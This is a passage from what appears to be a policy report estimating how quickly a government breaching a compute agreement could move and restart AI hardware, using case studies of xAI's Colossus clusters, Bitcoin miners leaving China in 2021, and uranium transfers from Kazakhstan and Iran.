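Moving a GB300 rack would be much like moving one of Twitter's racks, which were about the same height, at eight feet, and weighed 1.1 tonnes compared with the GB300's 1.5. But a GB300 rack uses far more power. X said that leaving Sacramento freed 48 megawatts, or about 9 kilowatts per rack, while a GB300 rack draws 132 kilowatts. The 1,389 racks in the example would therefore need almost four times as much power as everything Twitter removed, although there are only about a quarter as many.

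That makes the receiving site much harder to improvise. Portland's rooms needed upgrading even for 9-kilowatt racks. Meta boasted that a specialist team had replaced ordinary racks with GPU racks in five of its existing data centers "all in a matter of months", The Information reported. An emptied hall keeps its value, though. Musk's car company Tesla was renting Twitter's former space at NTT by mid-2023.

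A crew moving AI racks would also have to deal with the coolant and pack more carefully than Musk's did, so it would move fewer than 233 racks a day. But Musk's crew was very badly prepared, and a government could train its own crew and buy the equipment in advance. Makers of AI racks also expect them to travel. Fortune (2025) quoted Supermicro's chief executive as saying that the company assembles its racks in San Jose and that customers can then "plug and play". This is a sales pitch, but it suggests that a well-packed rack can survive a long journey.

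The Sacramento move least resembles moving a training cluster after the racks arrive. Most of Twitter's servers could handle requests separately, so its engineers could return them to service a few at a time and leave the broken ones for later. Engineers are much less able to do this with a training cluster, because its machines must all work together. The Sacramento move didn't test how long it takes to get such a cluster running, and xAI's Memphis cluster is a better guide to that.

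## xAI's Memphis cluster, 2024: from delivery to training

Installation is easiest to study in a cluster built from new machines, because nobody had to remove them from another site first. The best-documented example is Colossus, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It began with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, the same number as in the worked example. Accounts of it usually give 122 days for the whole build and 19 days from the first rack to the first training.

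### What the 122 days and the 19 days cover

Both figures appear in a press release from Nvidia (2024). The 122 days cover "the supporting facility" as well as the computer. The 19 days run from when the first rack rolled onto the floor until training began, so they come closer to measuring installation and bring-up. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, repeats the 122 days in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. SpaceX says there that xAI brought about 100,000 H100s online in that time, drawing about 130 megawatts, in the shell of an existing factory.

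Neither company gives the start and end dates of the counts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group's data center directory, estimates them from satellite images, company statements and official filings. It estimates that construction started on April 24, 2024, and that 100,000 GPUs were in place on September 2. That interval of 131 days fits the companies' claim fairly well.

Musk announced the start of training on July 22. If the 19 days ended that day, the first rack arrived on July 3. If the 122 days ended on September 2, they began on May 3, so half of them had passed before the first rack arrived.

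The number of GPUs training on day 19 is unknown. Data Center Dynamics cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that xAI had about 32,000 switched on at the time and would switch on the rest by the fourth quarter. The site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, enough for fewer than 6,000 GPUs at the 1.4 kilowatts each that Epoch AI's figures imply, although xAI was believed to have gas generators too. Data Center Dynamics doubted that real training had begun, since debugging would take some time. Epoch AI puts the number of GPUs running on August 11 at 25,000. The 19 days are therefore how long xAI took to start some training job on a fraction of the cluster, possibly a small one.

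The end of the 122 days is disputed as well. In early September, two people who knew about xAI's chip orders and the site's power said that fewer than half of the 100,000 chips were running, largely because the site lacked power or networking gear. Late that month, Semafor reported that xAI had just managed to run them all at once. By that account, the full cluster ran its first joint job about 12 weeks after the first rack.

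### Later expansions

xAI then doubled the cluster. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 92 days for this, but also 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 GPUs. Adding 122 and 92 gives only 214, which leaves two months unexplained. Part of the answer may be that xAI started the second count late. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 GPUs to February 17, 2025, so a 92-day count would begin on November 17, yet Nvidia had described the doubling as under way on October 28. Even in February, the jobs xAI reported used "150K+" GPUs and not the whole 200,000.

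Colossus 2, a few miles away, uses the newer rack-scale systems. SpaceX says it brought the first 110,000 GB200 GPUs online in 91 days and then 110,000 GB300s in 64. The 91 days clearly leave out a lot of site work, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 28, 2025, and the first working cluster to about October 19, nearly eight months later. Epoch AI believes another 220,000 GB300s were running by June 15, 2026, 70 days after the estimated completion of the previous batch.

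Operators rarely publish installation times, so these figures are valuable even though they are loosely defined. The last column of the table applies each pace to the 100,000 GPUs in the worked example.

| Batch | GPUs | Days | GPUs per day | Days for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, from first rack (inferred date) | 100,000 H100 | 61 | 1,640 | 61 |
| Colossus, doubling | 100,000 H100 and H200 | 92 | 1,090 | 92 |
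| Colossus 2, first batch | 110,000 GB200 | 91 | 1,210 | 83 |
| Colossus 2, second batch | 110,000 GB300 | 64 | 1,720 | 58 |
| Colossus 2, third batch (Epoch AI's dates) | 220,000 GB300 | 70 | 3,140 | 32 |

The installation rate for Colossus 2's second batch, its first of GB300s, works out to 24 racks a day. Ten docks could unload 960 racks a day, 40 times as many as crews could install if 24 a day were their maximum. Driving the racks another 1,500 kilometers would add one day to a job of about two months.

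A violator with a finished hall might well be faster than xAI. xAI received its racks as the factories delivered them and was still building power and cooling during installation, so its pace depended partly on its suppliers and builders. The third batch went in almost twice as fast as the second, although crews may have started on it before the second was complete. Three weeks to two months seems a reasonable range for 100,000 GPUs in a prepared hall. The low end would need a large, rehearsed crew and few problems in testing.

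### From the loading dock to a joint job

Installation begins with heavy but simple work. A crew rolls each rack into place, levels it and fixes it to the floor. Plumbers attach the supply and return hoses, check the loop for leaks with compressed gas, fill it and bleed out the air. Electricians connect the power feeds and test them before anyone switches the rack on. This takes hours per rack, but crews can work on different rows at once, so twice as many crews can install twice as many racks in the same time.

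Network cabling also grows with the number of GPUs. Colossus has three tiers of switches. If every tier can carry the full traffic, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 100,000 cables from the servers to the first tier and another 200,000 between the tiers. In the worked example, the receiving site has already laid the cables between tiers, which leaves the 100,000 from the servers. If a technician needs three minutes to clean, plug in and check each one, the work takes 5,000 hours, or five ten-hour days for 100 technicians. Technicians will plug some cables into the wrong port, where they may work but slow the traffic, so engineers use software to compare the actual connections with the plan.

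Firmware, the low-level software stored in the chips and network cards, should match across the cluster. Engineers send it to thousands of machines at once, so updating a thousand racks takes little longer than updating ten. The first fault tests also run on all the servers at once. Each server runs at full load by itself for some hours while software checks for memory errors, overheating and slow chips.

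Adding people does less to speed up joint testing. Engineers test communication within a rack, then across a row, then across the hall. Every GPU in a training job waits for the slowest, so one bad cable can hold back all 100,000. Engineers can look for it by splitting the cluster in two, testing each half and splitting the slow half again. Seventeen rounds are enough to isolate one GPU in 100,000. But some faults appear only under the full cluster's traffic, so splitting the cluster hides them, and finding them can take days of guesswork. This is the part of bring-up that gets harder with size, and it may explain some of the weeks between xAI's first training job and its first job on every GPU.

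Training can start while a cluster still has faults, and one this large will always have some. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Developers cope by saving the model's state often, keeping spare servers ready and restarting automatically. A government that took over an experienced AI company would get the software for this along with the chips.

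### What is different about used machines

Racks from a working data center have some advantages over new ones. Their operators have already found the parts that fail in the first weeks of use and know which servers are unreliable. Firmware and drivers are already installed, though 20 sites may have 20 slightly different versions. Engineers would still have to give the machines new network addresses and configure the training software for the new cluster's network layout.

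The physical connections will be worse than new. Dust gets into optical connectors when crews unplug them, and a speck on the end of a fiber can cause intermittent errors. Cables cut for one building may be too short for the next. Seals in the coolant couplings wear, and sites may have used different coolant mixtures, which crews should not combine without checking. Inside an NVL72 rack, vibration could loosen some of the 5,000 copper cables that link its GPUs, and repairing a fault there might require taking the back of the rack apart.

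Repairs could be a bigger problem than the faults themselves. xAI had new parts and help from Nvidia, which says the two companies built Colossus together. A government in open breach of a treaty might get neither parts nor help. It could take parts from racks it didn't need, but each rack it stripped would leave it with fewer GPUs.

No operator seems to have published a failure rate for AI servers after a move or a cold restart, so the rate used here is invented for illustration. If one compute tray in 100 failed during the move, 250 of the 25,000 trays in the worked example would be faulty, spread over some 230 of its 1,389 racks. For a job that needed every tray, the crew would have to repair about a sixth of the racks before the job could start.

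But engineers could set the job to use 16 of the 18 trays in each rack and leave the other two as spares. Only about one rack in the whole cluster would then have too many faults to take part. The job would lose a ninth of the computing power, which would stretch a 29-day run to about 33 days. At a failure rate of 1 percent, then, damage in transit would delay the violator by around four days even if it repaired almost nothing. At a rate of 10 percent, however, more than a quarter of the racks would have at least three bad trays, too many to take part.

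### Training before the last rack is in

xAI did not wait for the whole cluster before it announced that training had begun, and a violator wouldn't have to either. It could start with the first few thousand GPUs, pause the job from time to time, and restart it from the last saved state with more machines.

The gain is easy to estimate. Let D be the length of the run on the complete cluster and I the installation time, and suppose that crews install GPUs at a steady rate and each starts work at once. During installation, half the cluster is working on average, so it does I/2 days' worth of the run. The rest takes D − I/2, and the total is

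I + (D − I/2) = D + I/2

as long as I is no more than twice D. Take a 29-day run and the 58 days that 100,000 GPUs would need at the pace of Colossus 2's second batch. The model would be finished on day 58, when the last rack goes in. Waiting for the full cluster would take until day 87.

This is the best case for the violator. In practice, new racks need testing before they join, restarts take time, and a job that keeps changing size may use its GPUs less efficiently. Still, two months of installation might delay the finished model by only a little over one month. Other governments could easily overestimate how long they have to respond if they assumed that training would not start until the cluster was complete.

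Smaller runs would benefit even more from an early start. The 56 racks that would pass the European Union's threshold in a month would take little more than two days at 24 racks a day. They also avoid most of the problems of very large networks. xAI's 19 days may be too long an estimate for them if the hall and software are ready.

### If the site is not ready

This report has so far assumed that the receiving site already has power, cooling and a network. xAI started with an empty factory in Memphis, and its experience shows what happens when that assumption doesn't hold.

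Grid power came last. When Musk announced the start of training, the site had 8 megawatts from the grid, and an agreement for 50 more was due to be signed the following month. BigDATAwire (2025) reported in May 2025 that an on-site substation had come into service and that Colossus was drawing 150 megawatts from the grid. That was about a year after construction began and eight months after Epoch AI's date for the first 100,000 GPUs. In satellite images from September 2025, a third substation looked finished but had no visible connection to the building. The connecting cables were in place by February 2026.

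Gas turbines made up the shortfall in power. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI saw several in place but only partly connected on September 8, 2025, and they looked connected by October 19. xAI put them just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary turbines were powering the expansion a year later, amid fights over permits and pollution. A government building a cluster in violation of a treaty could presumably waive its own permit requirements.

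The turbines also show that a utility's limits need not hold for long. Fortune (2025) reported that the head of Memphis's utility had warned that xAI's planned expansion to a million GPUs might not be possible. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2026 the 440,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 had the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s.

Some of this generating equipment can travel by road. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) describes truck-mounted turbines at xAI's sites and plans to relocate mobile ones. If each unit supplied 16 megawatts, 12 of them could run the 1,389 racks in the worked example, and a few more could power the cooling. The turbines would need a large gas supply, so the violator would have to choose a site near a pipeline.

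Even the fastest builders struggle to add power as quickly as they add chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world, and they expect two new buildings at Colossus 2 to take only four to five months each. They write that at that speed, the company often identifies the power supply during construction. In September 2026, it planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year and was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*).

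Cooling took months too. Six months after land clearing began, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. An array of large dry coolers, absent in October 2025, was nearly complete in January and running by April. At the original Colossus, xAI removed some chillers in September 2025 before it had finished building the cooling towers to replace them. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's working capacity fell by a quarter and did not recover until November.

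No comparable date is public for network equipment, although the people who doubted xAI's count in September 2024 named it as one of the bottlenecks. Dispersing the GPUs might make network equipment scarcer. Suppose the 100,000 GPUs were split evenly among 20 sites, and every switch had 128 ports. Each site would need only two tiers of switches, or about 120 switches, which makes about 2,400 across all the sites. A single cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need three tiers and about 3,900 switches. A violator who moved all the GPUs to a site that had lost its own switches would have to buy or stockpile about 1,500 more, or accept a slower network.

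The table compares these times with the 25 hours a truck takes to cover 1,500 kilometers. The first four rows show times the company achieved or was expected to achieve at Memphis. The last row is the industry benchmark SpaceX quotes for a data center on undeveloped land.

| What the site lacks | Time | Equivalent number of 25-hour drives |
|---|---|---|
| A building (Colossus 2, 2026) | 4 to 5 months | 115 to 145 |
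| A large array of dry coolers (Colossus 2) | under 6 months | up to 160 |
| On-site power and cooling for about 240 megawatts (Colossus 2) | nearly 8 months | 220 |
| A 150-megawatt grid supply (Colossus) | about a year | 350 |
| Everything, for 100 megawatts | about 2 years | 700 |

A builder can do several of these jobs at once, so adding the times together would overstate the total. The times also don't measure how long a supplier would take to fill a new order, since xAI may have ordered equipment well before it appeared in a satellite image. A government planning a breach could also order early, but it would have to hide a construction project of several hundred megawatts from inspectors looking for one.

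An agreement that stripped large halls of their cooling, switches and power equipment could therefore delay a violator by months, whereas moving the chips farther away adds days. That would work only if the country had no other suitable site. Bitcoin miners struggled to find places to plug in their machines when they left China in 2021, but a government can take over sites that private firms can't. An aluminum smelter may already have a grid connection of several hundred megawatts, and a violator that seized one would need to add cooling and a network but could skip the year's wait for power.

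## Bitcoin miners leave China, 2021

In the summer of 2021 the Chinese authorities shut down hundreds of thousands of Bitcoin mining machines, and many of their owners tried to restart them abroad. Each of these specialized computers makes around 100 trillion guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and the first miner to find an answer earns new bitcoins. A machine draws about as much electricity as two space heaters but needs very little data, because it guesses independently of the others. The miners' experience therefore shows how long it takes to find power and floor space for relocated computers when nobody has to connect them into a cluster.

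### The shutdown

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's cabinet called for action against Bitcoin mining and trading (State Council of China, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks*, 2021). Provincial governments then issued orders to carry this out. Inner Mongolia banned mining the same month (Fortune, 2021). On June 9, officials in an industrial park in Xinjiang had until 2 p.m. to shut down the miners there (The Block, *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down*, 2021).

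Many miners expected more tolerance in Sichuan, which runs largely on hydropower, but on June 18 the province issued its own shutdown order. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) says the order listed 26 projects and gave officials until June 25 to cut their power. The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders* reports that Kevin Zhang of Foundry, an American mining firm, estimated that month that 70 percent of China's capacity was already off and that close to 90 percent soon would be.

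The network's total computing rate, or hashrate, fell immediately. Analysts measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low at 57.47 EH/s on June 27. Harper and Vera's *2021 Year-End Report* (2022) calculates a fall of roughly 60 percent from the spring peak.

The daily low is a rough estimate. Nobody measures the hashrate directly, so analysts infer it from how often miners solve a puzzle. Miners normally solve one every 10 minutes, but on June 27 they took 23 minutes on average. That makes about 63 solutions that day, and luck alone can easily change such a count by an eighth. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) gives a steadier figure, a 38 percent drop for June, and notes that this was roughly China's share of the network before the crackdown. That share had been three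 quarters in September 2019, so it had been shrinking for some time.

By December 21, 177 days after the low, the hashrate was back to 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. Besides relocated machines, this total includes machines that had never been in China and machines that never left, so the six-month recovery doesn't measure how long the move took.

### Where the recovery came from

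New machines supplied part of the recovered hashrate. Large North American miners had ordered them before the ban, and the chief executive of one miner, Marathon, told The Information that it was deploying another 70,000. Harper and Vera quote a forecast that factories would make enough machines in 2022 to add 9.5 to 15.5 EH/s a month. If output in late 2021 was already at the low end of that range, six months of production would account for 57 of the 136 EH/s that the network regained.

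Old machines also came back into use. Bitcoin miners share a fairly constant total reward, so those still mining after the ban earned far more. By Harper and Vera's figures, one EH/s earned 5 or 6 bitcoins a day before the ban and 9 or 10 just after it. At those rates, even the nearly obsolete Antminer S9 made money.

The Cambridge Centre also tracks where the machines are. Mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, tell it where their members connect from. The table converts shares into EH/s where the Centre published only percentages.

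| Reported hashrate (EH/s) | August 2021 | January 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 | +28.2 |
| China | 0 | 39.6 | +39.6 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 | +2.9 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 | −4.8 |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 | +0.6 |
| Whole network | 120.7 | 187.6 | +66.8 |

In the reported data, China supplied more than half of the growth in those five months, although mining there was illegal. Its hashrate rose from zero in August to 30.47 EH/s in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept working in secret all summer, using off-grid electricity and small scattered sites, and had disguised their location with virtual private networks (VPNs). By September they had apparently stopped disguising it.

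If so, the summer figures for other countries are too high. The centre knows of no meaningful mining in Ireland or Germany, yet together they accounted for 9 percent of the network in the August figures. The American figures also look suspicious. Reported US hashrate rose by 16.6 EH/s between June and August, which would have required nearly 500 more megawatts of power even if all the added machines were efficient Antminer S19 Pros. American hosting companies were turning customers away at the time. They may have opened some sites that were already under construction, but some of the machines counted as American were probably still in China.

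Kazakhstan's share of the network, which rose from 8.2 percent in April to 18.1 percent in August, is easier to believe because witnesses saw the machines arrive. Distance doesn't explain the pattern very well. Russia borders China and has abundant energy, but its reported hashrate fell by more than a third over the following months, while the United States, across the Pacific, gained the most outside China. The Cambridge Centre suggests that political risk put miners off Russia, and that cheap power, favorable laws and available hosting drew them to states such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky.

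### By air, sea and road

Fenghua International, a freight company in Guangzhou, handled the best-documented air shipment. In June 2021 it was flying 3,000 kilograms of mining machines to Maryland and advertising prices from $9.37 a kilogram. CoinDesk (2021) calculated that the load was about 200 machines, based on the S19 Pro's weight of about 15.2 kilograms. Thomas Heller of Compass Mining, an American firm, called it a small batch by the industry's standards.

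At that price, flying one machine across the Pacific cost about $142. Ostroff and Yu (2021), in *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’*, report that a new machine could cost $12,000 and that the United States charged a 25 percent tariff on computers from China. The tariff on a $12,000 machine would have been $3,000, more than 20 times the air freight.

Some owners sent their machines by sea, which was cheaper than flying but slower, and pandemic congestion added delays. Exact transit times are hard to find, but a rough estimate comes from Bit Digital, a New York company that did most of its mining in China. Its last machines had left China by September 30 and had reached North America by November 17 (Bit Digital, 2022). Seven weeks is far too long for a flight but plausible for a congested sea route with customs at both ends. Forkast reported that about four-fifths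 of the fleet had already arrived by the end of September.

*The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks carrying machines over the border into Kazakhstan. BIT Mining, a Chinese company unrelated to Bit Digital, was among the first to arrive. On June 19 it learned that its data center in Sichuan would lose power, and on June 21 it announced that 320 machines had reached Kazakhstan, according to CoinDesk's *Chinese Bitcoin Mining Company Delivers First Machines to Kazakhstan* (2021). The company had been preparing the move since May and had probably sent the machines before the notice came, so those two days don't show how long the trip took. The batch weighed about 5 tonnes, a quarter of a truckload.

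Preparing the machines also took work. Ostroff and Yu write that they break easily if shaken and that many came out of rural sheds dirty and rusty. Workers at a warehouse in Shenzhen cleaned, tested, repaired and repacked them before loading them onto planes. Bit Digital sold about 11,000 machines in the second quarter of 2021, some because it judged them unfit for the long journey.

Miners had moved machines within China for years. Bit Digital called it common practice to move them between sites with the seasons, as the supply and price of electricity changed. Miners are unlikely to have done this if a move between two working sites had cost them months of income.

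### Waiting for somewhere to plug in

Many of Bit Digital's mining machines were still idle months after leaving China because no working site had been ready for them. The company stopped mining in China on June 21, 2021. By the end of June, it had 14,500 machines on their way to the United States or awaiting installation there, and 9,484 still in China, according to The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US* (2021). The entire fleet was in North America by mid-November, but only 39 percent of it was running on March 15, 2022. CoinDesk (2022) reported that 10,462 machines were mining Bitcoin and 712 were mining Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, which left about 17,300 idle.

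Bit Digital had good reason to hurry, since its idle Bitcoin machines could have earned some $270,000 a day before costs at the rate Harper and Vera give for the end of 2021. It owned no sites but had contracts for more than 200 megawatts of hosting. Its chief executive's letter to US senators (Bullett 2022) shows that its machines running at five hosts' sites at the end of 2021 drew only about 27 megawatts. The company expected to have the rest of its machines running in the second half of 2022, at least seven months after they arrived.

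Hosting companies had predicted this. Dave Perrill, who ran Compute North, one of Bit Digital's hosts, expected computers to sit in warehouses for "six, nine, 12 months", according to The Business Standard's *Limited capacity, logistics to slow Chinese bitcoin miners' global shift*. In Siberia, the hosting company BitRiver estimated that miners wanted 2.5 gigawatts from it, 20 times what its three data centers could supply. A Kazakh host said his country didn't have enough finished space.

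*Bitcoin Miners Thwarted by Data Center Crunch* (Kochkodin, 2021) reports that some Chinese miners offered 6 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, though they would ideally have paid less than 5. These offers did not solve the problem quickly, because hosts still had to wait for transformers, switches and permission to connect to the grid. "Machines are no longer the bottleneck", said Meltem Demirors of the investment firm CoinShares.

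All of these people had something to sell, and hosts benefit from a shortage of hosting. Hardware prices are better evidence because they come from actual trades. If the machines had been hard to ship, they would have piled up in China and stayed scarce in North America, and the price gap between the two should have widened. Harper and Vera found that it narrowed, most in the six months after the ban.

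Mining machines were cheap on both continents. In November 2021, with bitcoin's price at a record, they cost 15 to 20 percent less than six months earlier, according to The Block's *Spot bitcoin mining hardware prices are lagging behind BTC's rally* (2021), and many were in warehouses because there weren't enough racks for them. Buyers normally get a discount for waiting, but that summer a machine for delivery in three months or more cost more than one available immediately. Harper and Vera take this as a sign that sellers thought current prices were too low. It would also make sense if buyers had nowhere to put a machine until autumn.

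BIT Mining, which already had a site, moved much faster than Bit Digital. In May it had agreed to build a 100-megawatt data center in Kazakhstan with a local partner, and it expected its first 320 machines to be running there by June 27, ChartExchange reported. By July 28 it had deployed 3,819, according to CoinDesk's *BIT Mining Buys 2,500 More Mining Machines for Kazakhstan Data Center* (2021). That was less than six weeks after it learned that Sichuan would cut its power. These are the company's own figures and cover one modest batch, but Bit Digital took about nine months to get a little over 11,000 machines running in North America, and several thousand of those had been there before the ban.

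Bit Digital's move was also slow. Its last machines arrived nearly five months after its shutdown in China, about seven weeks past the company's own target. Customs and crowded ports took up some of that time. The company may also have chosen slower shipping, since there was little point in paying for air freight if the machines would only sit in a warehouse.

Bit Digital began another move in late 2024, this time within North America, taking machines out of one host's sites and placing them with other hosts. Its working hashrate fell 35 percent between September and January, which The Energy Mag's *Bit Digital Relocates Bitcoin Miners to Soluna, KaboomRacks* (2025) attributes to downtime from the relocation.

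Even after miners reinstalled their machines abroad, they could lose power again. They brought more machines to Kazakhstan than its grid could reliably run. The country's hashrate peaked in October 2021, and repeated blackouts followed, then a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022. The government also raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered operations.

### A mining machine next to a GPU rack

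Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the GB300 rack, so the table assumes $4 million.

| | Antminer S19 Pro | GB300 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 15.2 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Power | 3.25 kW | 132 kW |
| Power per kilogram | 214 W | 88 W |
| Price | about $12,000 new in 2021 | about $4 million (assumed) |
| Price per kilogram | about $790 | about $2,700 |
| Cooling | built-in fans | liquid |
| Network | one ordinary cable | high-speed links to every GPU |

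One person can carry an S19 Pro, but moving a GB300 rack requires lifts and strong floors. The rack is worth more than three times as much per kilogram, so freight is an even smaller share of its value. At Fenghua's lowest price, flying the worked example's 1,389 packed racks would cost about $21 million, or 0.4 percent of their value.

Mining machines use more than twice as much power per tonne as GPU racks. A 20-tonne truckload of S19 Pros needs about 4 megawatts at its destination, while a truckload of 12 GB300 racks needs 1.6. Miners therefore ran out of electricity after relatively few deliveries, and a government moving GPUs could deliver more truckloads before running out.

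In almost every other way, the miners had it easier than operators of AI chips. A technician puts the machine on a shelf, connects power and a network cable, and enters the mining pool's address, and the machine starts earning within minutes. If one machine in ten fails, the owner loses only a tenth of the income. Joint testing, which took xAI weeks in Memphis, can have caused almost none of Bit Digital's delay. The buildings could also be crude. One of Bit Digital's hosts used a hangar from the Second World War, and another Bit Digital site consisted of containers. Even these machines waited months for power, and liquid-cooled racks have much stricter requirements.

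The miners also had to compete with one another for space. The demand BitRiver reported was about 14 times the power of the 1,389 racks, and it came from many owners who all needed new sites in the same few weeks. A government with an empty hall reserved for its own GPUs would not face this competition. Its position would be much like that of BIT Mining, which had arranged its site before it lost its power. If the hall had no electrical equipment, the government's position would be closer to Bit Digital's.

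## Enriched uranium: Kazakhstan in 1994 and Iran since 2025

Uranium needs no electricity, cooling or network when it arrives, so the kind of shortage that left Bit Digital's machines idle could not delay it. A large stock also fits in one or two vehicles. In 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from Kazakhstan halfway around the world. The operation took months, but distance accounted for little of that time, since each planeload spent less than a day in the air.

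### Project Sapphire

In the fall of 1993, US officials learned that the uranium was in a poorly protected factory in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). The National Security Archive (2014), a research group that publishes declassified records, says it was left over from a Soviet submarine project. A diplomat and an engineer from the US nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, saw it in March 1994. A US diplomat named Bogue recalled in an oral history published by ADST, an association that interviews former diplomats, that officials in Washington at first doubted the uranium was highly enriched. The US government agreed to remove it only after samples confirmed that it was.

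The declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report* gives dates for what followed. Energy Department specialists surveyed the factory, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, from August 3 to 6. On October 8 and 9, three C-5s, the US Air Force's largest transport aircraft, left for Kazakhstan with the equipment and a team of 31. The team included 25 technicians, who started repacking the uranium on October 14.

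The technicians found the uranium in 1,032 containers of various shapes and sizes. It included metal, oxide pellets, fuel rods made of a uranium-beryllium alloy, contaminated graphite blocks and residues from several production processes. The material weighed roughly 2,200 kilograms, including about 600 kilograms of uranium-235. The technicians worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, and by November 11 they had moved everything into 448 standard shipping containers, which Bogue thought looked like "little beer kegs".

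The team was ready to leave on November 16, but only three of the five planned C-5s had reached Turkey, where most of them were supposed to wait. The officers in charge couldn't account for the other two. Bad weather, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts then kept every aircraft away until November 19.

Trucks carrying the uranium left the plant at three in the morning on a freezing night, according to Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022), and Roza's *Inside the Air Force's secret mission to lift half a ton* mentions black ice on the road. One C-5 left on November 20 with half of the uranium-235, and the rest followed the next day.

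Accounts differ on whether two or three aircraft made the trip. The after-action report says two carried the team and the uranium, but its chronology lists one leaving on the first day and two on the second. The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire* says three. Perhaps the third flew out as a spare.

The C-5s flew nonstop to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, refueling three times in midair. The after-action report calls these the longest C-5 flights in history but gives no flight time. The shortest route is about 9,900 kilometers, which takes a little over 12 hours at 800 kilometers per hour, so 20 hours is a generous estimate that allows for a longer route and the refueling. Secure trucks then took the containers about 1,000 kilometers to Oak Ridge.

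### How the time divided

The table starts with the August survey and ends when the plane carrying the last of the uranium took off. It leaves out the drive to Oak Ridge, which has no recorded date.

| Stage | Dates in 1994 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying the plant | August 3 to 6 | 4 |
| Preparing in the United States | August 7 to October 7 | 62 |
| Flying the team and equipment in | October 8 to 10 | 3 |
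| Setting up | October 11 to 13 | 3 |
| Repacking | October 14 to November 11 | 29 |
| Resting and packing up equipment | November 12 to 15 | 4 |
| Waiting for aircraft | November 16 to 19 | 4 |
| Flying the uranium out | November 20 and 21 | 2 |

Flying the uranium out took two of the 111 days, because the aircraft left on different dates, and waiting for the aircraft took longer than that. Bogue said the whole project took "well over a year", which presumably includes the months of sampling and persuasion before the survey.

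If the factory had been 100 kilometers from Oak Ridge, the team would have avoided the flights in both directions and the wait for the C-5s, saving about nine days. It would still have needed the survey, the planning and the 29 days of repacking. If the factory had been twice as far away, each flight would have taken perhaps another 20 hours.

### Why the rules took longer than the distance

Repacking was slow partly because each container had to be safe to carry. Too much HEU packed too closely can start a chain reaction, which could give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though it would not be a nuclear explosion. Shippers therefore limit the amount in each container and use frames to hold the containers apart. The Sapphire containers held an average of 4.9 kilograms of material, including 1.3 kilograms of uranium-235, and the team fixed them together in groups of eight. To apply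 such a limit, technicians must know what is in the old container, and for residues and graphite they have to measure it.

Accounting also requires measurement, because the sender and the receiver both have to state how much uranium-235 was transferred. For the Sapphire material, an error of 4 percent would have been almost one significant quantity, which the IAEA sets at 25 kilograms for HEU. An inspector can account for a GPU by reading its serial number, without weighing it.

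Protecting the workers also took time. The team used up gloves, respirator filters and protective clothing much faster than expected and had to send for two more crates of supplies. At one point, a plant employee led two team members wearing respirators into a building where a container of beryllium and uranium was on fire.

All of this work depended on the condition of the material and on the rules, not on how far the uranium had to go. The Americans had good reason to follow the rules, since they were moving the uranium to make it safer.

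A government breaking an agreement could ignore many of these rules, as Musk's crew ignored Twitter's in Sacramento. Project Sapphire was more like the six-to-nine-month move that Twitter's managers had wanted. It shows how long a careful, authorized transfer of badly stored uranium can take, but not how quickly a state could move well-packed uranium it already controls.

Iran has uranium of that second kind.

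### Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent

Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. The other 8 kilograms, estimated from Iran's declarations and the plants' past output, would contain at most a fifth of a significant quantity.

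Those figures are for the uranium alone. Iran held it as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound that centrifuges process, and the fluorine brings the total to about 650 kilograms. The IAEA's reports give the chemical form but not the type of container. UF6 is solid at room temperature, and plants normally keep it in sealed metal cylinders. The cylinders for highly enriched material are small, for the same reason the Sapphire containers were. A standard American model is about the size of a diver's air tank and holds up to 25 kilograms of UF6, so Iran's stock would need 27 of them.

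Iran had no repacking job like the one at Ulba because its uranium was in a single chemical form and inspectors had already measured nearly all of it. A crew could load it in hours if it left off the protective outer packaging that international transport rules require.

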